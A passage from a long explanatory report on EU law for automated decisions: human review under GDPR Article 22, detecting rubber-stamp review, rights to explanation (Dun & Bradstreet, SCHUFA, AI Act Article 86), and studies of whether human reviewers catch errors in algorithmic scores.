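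The directive also protects human overseers. Platforms must employ enough of them, give them the authority to override automated decisions, and not dismiss or discipline them for using it. This addresses the incentive problem that Ines faces more directly than the guidance on Article 22 does. But the rule on suspensions requires only that a human make the decision, and does not specify how carefully. A platform may therefore be tempted to have an employee approve hundreds of suspensions in an afternoon. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, so it is not yet known how courts will treat this.

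The Digital Services Act requires less human involvement. A platform may remove a post or suspend an account automatically. If the user complains, the platform may not decide the complaint solely by automated means, and appropriately qualified staff must supervise the decision. Users have at least six months to complain, and the procedure must be free. Small companies are generally exempt.

"Supervise" is weaker than "review". It could mean that an employee reads every complaint, or that software drafts the answers and an employee approves them in batches. The ban on purely automated decisions suggests that the employee has to contribute something to each answer. But a large platform receives far more complaints than a lender, which gives it a much stronger financial reason to keep that contribution small.

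### How to detect rubber-stamping

Many companies wrongly believe that a human is involved in their decisions. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report on automated recruitment, reports that most of the British employers the regulator asked thought their software only supported their decisions. They required hiring managers to look at each candidate's score and select people for the next stage by hand. But the evidence suggested that managers were unlikely to read low-scoring candidates' answers, especially when there were many applications.

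In the ICO's case study, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review every score, but concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers these rejections solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button. One hiring process can therefore contain both human and automated decisions, and an employer cannot defend the rejections by showing that the manager reviewed the green candidates carefully.

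The obvious measure is the override rate, the share of cases in which the reviewer departs from the software's result. An authority should calculate this rate separately for candidates the software marks red, since they may need protection from a wrong rejection and the overall rate can mislead. Suppose a tool marks 200 candidates green and 800 red. The manager studies the green candidates and rejects 80 of them, then confirms all 800 red results. She has departed from the tool in 80 of 1,000 cases, or 8%, which looks like independent judgment, but she has not overridden any of the red results.

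Software may be right nearly every time, so a reversal rate near zero does not prove that the human review is a sham. Suppose a lender's staff review 1,000 automated refusals before they go out and reverse five. To check whether five is too few, an authority could draw a random sample of 200 refusals and have experienced credit officers decide them without seeing the score or the first reviewer's answer. If the officers approve two of the 200, or 1%, five reversals in 1,000 is somewhat low but not suspicious. If they approve 24, or 12%, about 120 of the 1,000 refusals deserved a different result and the staff missed nearly all of them.

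Credit officers also disagree, so some of those 24 cases may be matters of opinion. Two officers should decide each file independently, and the authority should focus on the refusals both would have reversed. It could also have the lender add invented applications that contain a clear mistake, such as a debtor's date of birth that does not match the applicant's. A reviewer who misses most of these is not examining the files.

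A high override rate may reveal a fault in the software, which is why the ICO tells companies to monitor the results of the reviews people request. A company might therefore worry about a high rate as well as a low one, which can make its reviewers look useless. The authority can resolve this by checking individual files to see whether the reviewer had good reasons for agreeing or disagreeing with the software. A reviewer who agrees after examining the evidence has done her job. In one of the ICO's examples, an HR manager reviews the data from a clocking-in system before warning an employee about lateness, and this is a human decision even though it follows the system's result.

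Time per case is better evidence of a sham review than of a genuine one. If the manager in the example confirmed her 800 red results in 40 minutes, she spent an average of three seconds on each and cannot have read the answers. Austria's regulator applied the same reasoning to the electricity supplier that refused a customer within a minute. A long review proves much less, because the employee may have left the file open while doing something else. Averages can hide rushed reviews, since a manager who spends ten minutes on each green candidate and three seconds on each red one still averages about two minutes per candidate.

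Logs can fill some of these gaps by recording which documents the reviewer opened and when. A log would show that Tom confirmed the refusal without opening Marta's letter. The written reasons help too, because 300 refusals with the same sentence suggest that nobody considered them individually. Guidance from ADGM, Abu Dhabi's financial centre, also states that reviewers must not "routinely" apply automated recommendations.

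The screen's design may also influence the reviewer's decision. Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*, a compliance company's article, recommends checking whether overriding the tool takes extra effort or has consequences for the reviewer. If confirming takes one click but changing the result requires a long justification and a manager's signature, reviewers under time pressure will tend to confirm. An authority can discover this by watching an employee work through ten files, which may reveal more than the company's written procedure.

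Data protection authorities have the power to do most of this. They can carry out audits, obtain access to a company's premises and data, and order it to provide information. But they usually lack staff, and a properly designed sample is expensive. Detailed logging is also a way of monitoring employees, whose personal data the GDPR protects too. A company that records every click to prove its reviews are genuine may end up pressing its reviewers to work faster, so it should limit what it records and who can use it.

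Spot checks are useful for testing a review process but cannot replace it. If a lender has an employee examine one in 20 refusals, the other 19 applicants have had no human involvement. The ICO therefore does not accept occasional checks as meaningful involvement in every decision. It also does not accept them as a substitute for a review on request, because the lender chooses which files to check and may not choose the file of the applicant who asked.

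### The joint action on recruitment in 2027

European regulators will soon have a chance to test these methods on employers. On 11 November 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) chose automated decisions in recruitment as the topic of its next coordinated enforcement action, in which national authorities investigate the same subject in parallel. The action will start in 2027 and cover tools for screening candidates, including those that use AI.

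The authorities will examine how employers comply with the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, and with the related right of access. The two rights are linked because a rejected candidate usually does not know how the employer chose. If she requests her data and learns that the tool marked her red, she has a reason to ask whether anyone read her application. If the employer replies that people make its decisions, an authority can check that answer against the hiring manager's logs.

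The EDPB has not published a questionnaire or a common test for meaningful involvement, so it is too early to know whether investigators will measure override rates or mainly read policies. Participation is voluntary for national authorities, so a candidate's chances of benefiting will depend partly on whether her country's authority joins.

Many employers probably reject candidates without genuine human review. The ICO cites a survey of 1,000 British HR and recruitment professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% reported that they automated rejections entirely. Zinc sells services to recruiters, and its respondents may not represent employers elsewhere in Europe. The figure also leaves out employers like the one in the traffic-light case, who would truthfully answer that a manager rejects every candidate.

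Investigators will also have to look for people whom nobody formally rejected. Privacy Track points out that a tool can determine the outcome just by hiding low-ranked candidates from the recruiter's default view. These candidates appear on no list of refusals, and the recruiter may never have seen their names. To find them, an authority would have to start with all the applications and check which ones a person opened.

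## What people must be told, and how they contest a decision

Jason, a Dutch man, had waited a long time for social housing without being invited to view a home. He asked for his data and learned that software had miscalculated his income and excluded him in an initial selection, according to PPC Land's *Most Dutch people do not know their rights when algorithms decide* (2026). Until he saw the data, he could not have told anyone what to correct.

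A review under Article 22 depends on this sort of knowledge. If Marta does not know that software refused her loan, she has no reason to ask for a human to review the decision. If she knows this but has never seen the unpaid debt in her file, she can only ask the reviewer to look again, and a reviewer who trusts the file will find nothing wrong. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, warns in *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026) that job applicants who cannot see the results of an assessment can hardly defend themselves against it.

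### What the controller owes, and when

The GDPR spreads its information duties over several articles, which apply at different times.

| When | What Marta should get | Does she have to ask? |
|---|---|---|
| When the lender collects her data (Article 13) | Notice of automated decision-making, "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the likely consequences | No |
| Usually within a month of a company obtaining her data from someone else (Article 14) | The same information, and where the data came from | No |
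| At any time, including after the refusal (Article 15) | A copy of her data, and the information about the logic | Yes |
| After the decision (Article 22(3)) | Human intervention, and a chance to state her view and contest the result | Yes |

The information people receive without asking comes early, usually in a privacy notice that few of them read. According to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), most people who discover an automated decision do so through the right of access in Article 15.

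Article 13 lists rights that a company must mention when it collects data, such as access, correction and objection, but human intervention is not on the list. The Dutch authority's draft guidance on explanations would require organisations to tell people that they can obtain human intervention, express a view and challenge the decision, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on guidance on right to explanation*.

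### Does the GDPR contain a right to an explanation?

For years, lawyers disagreed about whether people refused by an automated decision could demand the reasons for their refusal or only a general description of how the software works.

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that the GDPR contains no right to an explanation of individual decisions. A company has to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" when it collects the data, before there is any decision to explain, and the right of access is worded the same way. Selbst and Powles replied that information is "meaningful" only if it helps people use their rights. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) similarly treats some explanation as a precondition for contesting a decision, and adds that France and Hungary wrote a right to an explanation into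 national law.

The drafting history supported the sceptics, because the legislators put the explanation in Recital 71 but not in Article 22(3). But their reading would have greatly weakened the right to contest a decision. Marta might be able to contest hers without an explanation, since a copy of her data shows the debt, but an applicant whose data were all correct would have nothing on which to base a challenge.

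In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) still denied that the GDPR contained a binding right to explanation. But they wanted companies to explain all automated decisions, including favourable ones and those in which a human took part.

### The answer in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*

The Court of Justice settled the main point on 27 February 2025, in the case of a customer known as CK. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused her a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her creditworthiness as insufficient. The refusal was hard to understand because her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025).

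An Austrian court found that the agency had breached the GDPR by failing to give her meaningful information about the logic, or at least by failing to justify properly why it could not. The court that had to enforce this finding did not know exactly what the agency had to hand over, so it asked the Court of Justice.

According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the controller must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. It could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. The explanation must enable her to understand and challenge the decision.

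Sending her the algorithm does not meet this standard, because it is neither concise nor intelligible enough. A credit model may combine hundreds of inputs, and an applicant who received the complete formula would still have to work out which inputs mattered in her case.

The Court derived this duty to explain from the right of access, so it now matters much less that Article 22(3) doesn't mention an explanation, though Marta still has to ask for one.

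Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. The Court requires a company that objects to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much she may see. The company therefore no longer makes the final decision about what to disclose, but an applicant may have to wait for a legal procedure to finish before she learns why it refused her a phone contract. National law may not exclude access as a rule whenever a trade secret is at stake. datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* (2025) identifies the Austrian provision at issue as Section 4(6) of the country's Data Protection Act.

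These procedures are not always slow. Rijo reports that in May 2025 an Austrian court applied the judgment and gave a credit agency four weeks to provide proper information.

Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), has since limited who can demand the explanation. In a case it decided on 11 June, a mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in 2019. A lower court held that the credit agency had to explain the score, because a poor one could lead such a company to automatically refuse payment by invoice or instalments. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned this ruling because the lower court had not established that anyone had actually made such a decision about the man.

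If an online shop simply does not offer a customer payment by invoice, she may need the explanation to find out whether there was an automated decision, but she can demand it only if there was one. She could first ask the agency which companies received her score, since the ordinary right of access covers that, and then ask those companies how they used it.

### Three ways to explain Marta's refusal

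Suppose the lender gives applicants one point for every €100 of monthly income and two for every year at their current address, and deducts one for every €50 of unpaid debt. An applicant needs 16 points. Marta earns €2,400 a month and has lived at her address for three years, which gives her 30 points. Her record also shows €900 of unpaid debt that belongs to the other woman. The lender deducts 18 points for it, which leaves Marta with 12, four fewer than she needs.

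The lender could explain this in three ways.

| Explanation | What Marta might read | Wrong input | Wrong rule | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General logic | "We consider your income, your time at your address and your unpaid debts." | Does not reveal it | Can reveal it, if detailed enough | Reveals it only if a listed factor is suspicious |
| Main factors in this decision | "Unpaid debt of €900: minus 18 points." | Usually reveals it | Sometimes reveals it | Reveals it if a suspicious factor counted heavily |
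| Counterfactual | "With €200 less debt, we would have accepted you." | Reveals it only if it mentions the wrong item | Rarely reveals it | Can reveal direct use of gender or language |

Seeing the main factors in the decision helps Marta most, because they include a debt she has never had. An explanation of the general logic would be the same for every applicant, so she would learn nothing from it about her own file.

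When the rule itself is wrong, an explanation of the general logic can be more useful. Daniel, the Australian in the Robodebt example, would have spotted the error if the government had told him that it divided his annual income by 26. He would not have spotted it from a vaguer sentence such as "we compare your reports with tax records".

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the person's data that would have produced a different result. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 who learns that she would have got the loan with £45,000. This gives her something to aim for, and the lender can tell her without revealing how its model works, so trade secrets are less of an obstacle.

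But a counterfactual explanation could mislead Marta. The lender's statement about €200 less debt is true, since €700 of debt would have taken 14 points off her score and left her with exactly 16. She might conclude that she should pay somebody €200, when she owes nothing. It is also true that she needed €400 more monthly income, or two more years at her address. If the lender told her only about income, she would not learn about the debt. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several counterfactuals, which reduces this risk unless the lender chooses only the convenient ones.

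Freiesleben and colleagues explain the difficulty by separating two aims. A person who seeks recourse accepts the decision and wants to know what to change, whereas a person who contests the decision thinks it is wrong. Counterfactuals suit the first aim better. Suppose the lender accepts another applicant who has Marta's income and address but €700 of debt. If the two women are so similar that they should get the same answer, the lender made a mistake about one of them, but the mistake may have been accepting the other applicant. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a counterfactual can show at most an error somewhere near the applicant's case, even if she is right about which cases are alike.

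One proposal is to tell people how much equally good models disagree about them. Training involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers a model starts from, so the same data can produce many models that are about equally accurate overall but give different answers about the same person. Suppose a lender trains 100 such models, and 40 of them would accept Marta's loan application. If the lender should accept her by its own standard, 60 models are wrong about her, and if it should refuse her, 40 are wrong. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about her.

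The calculation assumes that Marta's data are correct and that the lender has no good reason to prefer the model it uses. It would give a reviewer a good reason not to defer to the score, but it would not prove that she deserves the loan. The lender would also have to pay for training the extra models.

Bias is harder to expose. PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) describes a Finnish man who asked why a lender had automatically rejected him. He learned that he would have received the loan had he been a woman or a native Swedish speaker. A counterfactual like this reveals bias well when the software uses sex or language directly. If the software uses a proxy, as the Dutch tax authority did with the age of identification numbers, the person may learn only that an older number would have helped.

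### Can companies explain their models?

The lender's points formula is easy to explain because each input adds or removes a fixed number of points. In a complicated model, the effect of a debt may depend on income, the age of the account and dozens of other inputs. Methods such as SHAP estimate each input's contribution by averaging how much the result changes when that input is added to different combinations of the others.

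State and colleagues showed legal experts explanations of a credit decision, including some from SHAP. Nine completed a questionnaire and six gave interviews. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information, and they disagreed on whether the explanations complied with the GDPR. The group was small, but its members work on law and AI, so most loan applicants would probably find the explanations even harder to understand.

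The Dutch authority published its draft guidance on 21 April 2026 and took comments until 26 May, according to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026). As PPC Land summarises the draft, the personal explanation should list which of the person's data influenced the decision, describe the main parts of the algorithm, for example its weights, and show how the data led to the result. It should also avoid jargon. The authority gives a bad example in which an applicant reads that she scored high on "FEAT_1_V.0.1", and a better version in which she reads that the size of the loan was the most important factor.

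The authority doubts that any available technique can sufficiently explain the most opaque models. An organisation must therefore check, before it uses a model, whether it will be able to explain the model's decisions. A large language model's description of its own answer does not count as an explanation, because the model cannot evaluate the parameters that produced the answer.

This could be the guidance's most important practical effect. If a lender cannot tell Marta which data lowered her score, the problem is its choice of software, which a better-written letter will not fix. A simpler model may be less accurate, but the lender's reviewers will also find it easier to see what went wrong.

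### Expressing a view, obtaining intervention and contesting

Under Article 22(3) of the GDPR, Marta can ask for human intervention, give her own view and challenge the refusal. The wording doesn't make any of these rights depend on another, so a person can probably use them separately, although a single letter will usually combine them.

She can express her view by giving the lender information or arguments, such as details of her new job contract, without claiming that anyone has made a mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues think this right covers facts that the model never considered. She can also ask, without giving a reason, for human intervention, in which a person re-examines the refusal. If she does not know what is in her file, asking for this may be all she can do at first.

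When a loan applicant contests a refusal, she claims that it is wrong and expects an answer. The lender therefore needs a procedure for receiving and answering objections. State and colleagues point out that neither the GDPR nor the regulators' guidelines describe this procedure in any detail.

Contesting a decision can also raise questions that an explanation does not answer. *Contestable Black Boxes* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2020) defines contesting as checking afterwards whether a decision followed the relevant rules. Suppose a law forbids lenders to count disputed debts. Marta's lender could accurately explain that a disputed debt lowered her score without mentioning that the law forbade counting it.

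Under one proposal, organisations would write the legal requirements for each system in a precise, machine-readable form and keep detailed records, so that somebody could test a contested decision against those requirements. The records would have to include the version of the software in use at the time, because a model that has since changed might produce a different result. The method works best for clear rules such as "do not count disputed debts", which are easier to test than broad ones such as "treat applicants fairly".

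### What a successful challenge yields

If the lender accepts Marta's objection, it can give her the loan. Authorities and courts can order other remedies, but these rarely include what the person originally wanted.

OQ, whose complaint led to the *SCHUFA* judgment of 2023, had applied for a €5,000 loan in July 2018. SCHUFA gave the lender a score of 85.96%, which the lender classed as a "significantly increased to high risk", even though SCHUFA had no negative entries about her payments. On 19 November 2025 the administrative court in Wiesbaden ruled that SCHUFA had not explained the score properly, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*.

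SCHUFA has to tell her which data it used, why they help to predict repayment and whether her neighbourhood played a part. It must rank the factors by influence, explain how changes in the data would alter the score and say why 85.96% meant high risk. It may keep its formulas and statistical comparison groups secret. IHK Saarland's *Newsletter Datenschutz* (2026) stresses in its summary of the ruling that general information is not enough.

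The court directed its order at the data protection authority of Hesse, not at SCHUFA. The authority must take action against SCHUFA but can choose how. The court also allowed an appeal. OQ won the right to a better explanation more than seven years after being refused a €5,000 loan in 2018, too late for it to be of much use. Future applicants may gain more, because in April 2025 SCHUFA announced a new score based on twelve criteria with published point values, instead of more than 250 possible factors. The court saw no plausible reason to keep the old score secret any longer.

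Other German courts have given claimants more immediate relief. The regional court in Bamberg prohibited SCHUFA from producing and passing on a claimant's fully automated score, according to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*. A court in Bremen awarded €1,000 in damages to a man whose score had kept him from renting a home or getting insurance, as IamExpat's *Consumers can’t be denied contracts based on auto SCHUFA score, court rules* reports. But some German courts have rejected requests for the weights behind a score because they considered the weights trade secrets.

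A complaint can also lead to a fine, which goes to the state. In 2025 Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000. Its software had refused credit cards to several customers with good credit, and the company did not adequately answer when they asked why. HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), the authority's own statement, adds that the company cooperated and improved its procedures, which reduced the fine considerably. In 2023 Berlin's authority fined Deutsche Kreditbank €300,000 over a similar refusal, according to the Enforcement Tracker.

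CK, OQ and the customers in Hamburg and Berlin all had good credit or no negative entries, so they had a strong reason to suspect an error. An applicant with a modest income and one old unpaid bill might assume the software was right, even if the same sort of error had affected her.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from a high-risk AI system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. State and colleagues note that early drafts of the Act contained no such right.

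Article 86 can apply even when a decision is not solely automated. If an employee of Marta's lender had read the score and then refused the loan, Article 86 could still entitle Marta to an explanation, since assessing creditworthiness is a high-risk use, but it would not entitle her to a human review. The article covers only AI systems, which probably excludes software that applies simple fixed rules like those of Robodebt, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

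Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, like most of the Act. The postponement to 2 December 2027 seems to cover the chapter on high-risk systems. Article 86 is in a later chapter, so on that reading it already applies. But a lender could object that no system is legally high-risk until the rules for classifying such systems apply, so applicants may not be able to rely confidently on Article 86 before December 2027.

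### How many people use their rights

In April 2025 a research firm surveyed 1,480 residents for the Dutch data protection authority, which published the results a year later. PPC Land reports that 37% did not know they had a right to human intervention. Even among the most digitally skilled, 40% did not know. More people knew about older rights, with 89% aware that they could ask what an organisation does with their data and 81% aware that they could have it corrected or deleted.

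The true figure may be higher, because the respondents belonged to a citizens' panel and only 15% of those invited completed the survey. Some who gave the right answer may also have guessed. The list of rights included an invented one, "not to be treated by a computer", and 37% thought it was real.

Knowing about the right does not help people who do not suspect that a machine made the decision. In the survey, only 36% of respondents thought that an algorithm was a probable cause in a case like Jason's, and 39% thought so for repeated rejections by large employers.

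Nineteen percent of respondents had experienced an adverse decision that the organisation could not explain. Of these, 44% complained to the organisation, 5% went to the data protection authority and 39% did not complain at all. Among those who did not complain, 31% did not know that they could and 27% did not know where or how. Only 18% saw no point in it, so better information might persuade many of the others to complain. The question covered decisions by people as well as by machines, and a complaint is not necessarily a request for human review.

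There seem to be no published figures on how often people request a review under Article 22, or how often the reviewer changes the result. The GDPR does not require companies to record either number. Banks and online retailers in Germany estimate that about 6% of credit refusals are unjustified, according to institut für finanzdienstleistungen's *Zu viel Standardisierung führt zu ungerechtfertigter Verweigerung von Krediten* (2024). At that rate, 60 of every 1,000 refusals would be unjustified, and if those 60 applicants complained as often as the Dutch respondents did, about 26 would contact the lender.

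Online platforms are more open to scrutiny because the Digital Services Act requires larger ones to publish how many complaints they receive about their moderation decisions and how many decisions they reverse. A similar duty for lenders and employers would show whether people use the right to human intervention and whether it ever changes a decision.

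## Whether human reviewers catch machine errors

Human reviewers catch some machine errors, miss many others and make mistakes of their own. They do best when they have time to compare the machine's answer with separate evidence.

Nobody seems to have measured whether human reviewers catch machine errors in reviews under Article 22. The nearest evidence comes from experiments, courts and public agencies where people saw a machine's recommendation and then made the decision. These people usually had no letter from the applicant, so the results apply more to checks before a decision than to reviews the applicant has requested. Most of the experiments also use artificial checking tasks, as *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out.

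### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

In American courts, a company that sues someone over a debt can win by default if the person never responds. In Los Angeles County only 6% respond, so people depend on the court's staff to stop unfounded claims. The staff have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen legal requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 188 cases that the court had granted and found that 4% had a defect that should have prevented any judgment, such as a debt too old to sue over. In a random sample of 92 requests, six had such a defect, but the court had rejected none on these grounds. No software had misled the staff, so these errors show how much people miss when they are rushed.

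The researchers then had 66 law students review such cases, with up to ten minutes for each. Some worked alone, while others saw recommendations from an AI assistant that quoted the relevant passages of the file. The assisted students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took about a quarter less time. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but accepted a few that students working alone had avoided.

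The assistant mainly helped students avoid rejecting sound claims. Students working alone wrongly found a fatal defect in 18% of the sound cases, compared with 9% for assisted students. Only 11 of the 204 reviews in each group involved a case with a fatal defect. Unaided students caught eight of these, and assisted students caught nine. Even the unaided students did far better than the court, probably because they had more time and a checklist.

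A biased recommendation can lead people to discriminate when they otherwise would not. Researchers at the University of Washington asked 528 people to choose among equally qualified applicants for 16 occupations. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that participants saw simulated AI recommendations with varying degrees of racial bias. Without AI, people chose applicants from each group at equal rates, but *BiasLab* (2026) reports that they chose the favoured applicants up to 90% of the time when the advice was biased. Because the applicants were equally qualified, checking any single file would not have revealed a mistake.

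The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. A lender that requires a long justification before an employee can approve Marta's loan may therefore get fewer corrections, even from employees who want to do the job well.

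Doctors are also susceptible to automation bias. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. This figure does not show whether they made more errors with the software than without it.

### Child welfare staff with a faulty score

The best-known evidence that people can catch machine errors comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In August 2016 the county began giving the staff of its child abuse hotline a score from 1 to 20 for each call. The score predicted how likely the authorities were to remove a child from the home or to receive another call about the child. If the score for removal reached 18, staff needed a supervisor's approval to skip an investigation. The fault made some scores wrong, partly because the database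 returned zeros where the family had a record.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later calculated what the scores should have been. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the others. They seem to have chosen well, since social workers offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, but to only 15% of the other investigated families in this range.

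Staff were worse at noticing scores that were too high, the errors that can cause someone to be wrongly flagged. They investigated 66% of all cases that the software marked for mandatory investigation, and 57% of those it marked by mistake. At lower scores, an overestimate had no clear effect on their decisions. Some families with overestimated scores may have needed an investigation anyway, since even a correctly calculated score is only a prediction.

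De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff had heard the call and could look up the family's records, which still contained the correct information. The staff had also learned the job before the county introduced the score, and people hired later might rely on it more. The study examined past decisions, so it cannot separate these explanations.

### Professionals with a fair or a biased adviser

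The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested people who might have to oversee such systems under European law. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to.

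The applicants were people who had earlier done timed addition or decided how much of a loan to pay back. The researchers therefore knew how each had performed, and paid the professionals more for choosing better performers. Some professionals decided alone, while others saw grades from either a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans.

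Participants knew which model they had, and the researchers warned them that the generic model could lead them to discriminate. They followed the generic model as often as the fair one. They did not follow either model very closely, and chose the applicant with the much better grade only about 55% of the time.

But the grades still influenced their choices. Professionals who decided alone favoured women. Those who used the fair model treated men and women about equally, while those who used the generic model favoured men and also discriminated against Italians. The fair model did not remove bias by nationality. A reviewer who often disagrees with the software can still pass on its bias, so a high override rate does not prove independent judgment.

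The payments may have encouraged this, since most participants would have earned more by always following their model, including the discriminatory one. Real employees can face similar pressure. In interviews afterwards, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of what was fair. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the software.

People may be more likely to follow advice when it fits what they already believe. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested this in Dutch experiments published in 2023. Participants followed advice more readily when it matched stereotypes about an ethnic group, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. But the pattern did not appear among 1,345 civil servants tested soon after the childcare benefits scandal. The researchers suspect that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.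 If so, that alertness may fade as people forget the scandal.

### Bail judges who overrule an algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 cases in which 62 bail judges in a large American city decided whether to release a defendant before trial. An algorithm estimated the risk that each defendant would miss court or be arrested again, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode it in 18% of cases, including more than half of those in which it recommended detention.

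Lenient judges release more risky defendants, so their defendants will tend to break the rules more often even if the judges predict risk well. To allow for this, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 of 100 defendants, they estimated how often the 80 with the lowest risk scores would have broken the rules. They couldn't observe this for defendants who stayed in jail, but because the court assigned judges more or less at random, they could estimate it from similar defendants whom other judges had released.

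The judges' overrides increased misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 10% beat it. Nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

The best judges were no more experienced than the others but much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money problems, which the algorithm did not consider, while the weaker judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which somebody else had committed a serious violent offence while on release.

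These judges had little chance to learn anything from the defendant. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes, and they typically asked no questions. The study is therefore strong evidence against letting officials adjust a risk score from paperwork alone, but weaker evidence about reviewers who hear a person's explanation and check it.

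Public pressure did not improve the judges' decisions either. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election followed algorithmic recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote, then returned to their usual practice. Misconduct rates hardly changed.

### Why the results differ

The hotline staff could tell when a score was wrong because they had an independent source of information. The participants in the Commission's experiment saw only the facts the model had already graded, so they had little basis for a better answer. The bail judges had extra information, but most used it badly.

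The bail judges' task was also harder. A reviewer can check the file to see whether a debt is too old to sue over, but nobody can look up whether a defendant will return to court. A bail judge also never finds out how a detained defendant would have behaved, so she cannot learn from wrongly detaining someone.

Experience with the task seems to help reviewers catch machine errors. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, who had no stake in the decisions and good reason to hurry. All four studies that found no bias tested experts on the kind of work they normally do. But the bail judges were also professionals doing their usual work, so experience alone is not enough.

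This is encouraging if the debt belongs to another woman, because the reviewer can check that fact by comparing two birth dates. But if the debt is Marta's and she sends in her new job contract, the reviewer has to make a prediction, and will do so more like a bail judge. The reviewer might give the contract too much weight because Marta writes well, or too little because another borrower with a new job has just defaulted.

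These explanations come from comparing studies that differ in many ways. An experiment could test them directly by giving the same reviewers the same files with and without a letter from the applicant, but none of these studies did this.

### The 4,950 wrongly flagged claimants

In the earlier example, software flagged 5,850 of 100,000 benefit claims as fraudulent, but 4,950 of the flagged claimants were honest. Suppose the agency stops paying everyone flagged unless a reviewer clears them. Reviewers clear 60% of the honest claimants whose files they see and 10% of the fraudulent ones. If the agency reviews files only on request, 5% of each group asks for a review. All these rates are illustrative.

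| | Review on request | Review before effect |
|---|---|---|
| Files reviewed | about 293 | 5,850 |
| Honest claimants cleared | about 149 | 2,970 |
| Honest claimants not cleared | about 4,801 | 1,980 |
| Fraudulent claimants wrongly cleared | about 5 | 90 |
| Staff time at 30 minutes per file | about 146 hours | 2,925 hours |

The reviewers are equally good in both columns. Review on request corrects so few errors because 95% of the honest claimants never ask for it. In the Dutch survey, 44% of dissatisfied people complained to the organisation. If the same share of honest claimants asked for review, reviewers would clear about 1,307 of them, still less than half as many as if they checked everyone.

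Checking everyone takes 20 times as much staff time as review on request and clears 85 more fraudulent claimants. Both methods take about an hour of staff time for each honest claimant they clear. Whether checking everyone is worthwhile depends partly on what happens to people before a mistake is corrected. An honest claimant who loses her benefit may miss the rent, whereas the agency can sometimes recover money it has wrongly paid.

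Review on request could clear more people per review if those who ask also send evidence. Suppose the evidence lets reviewers recognise 80% of the honest claimants who ask, instead of 60%. At a request rate of 5%, they would clear 198 people. Three quarters of all honest claimants would have to ask to match the 2,970 in the last column. The systems in Michigan and Britain penalised people who did not answer letters, so such a high rate is unlikely.

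If a human genuinely checks a case before the decision, the decision is no longer solely automated, so the 1,980 honest claimants whom the reviewers miss cannot demand another review under Article 22. They would depend on the appeals that benefits law provides. An agency that wants to catch as many errors as possible should therefore also offer a review after the decision, even where the GDPR does not require one.

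### When the machine is usually right

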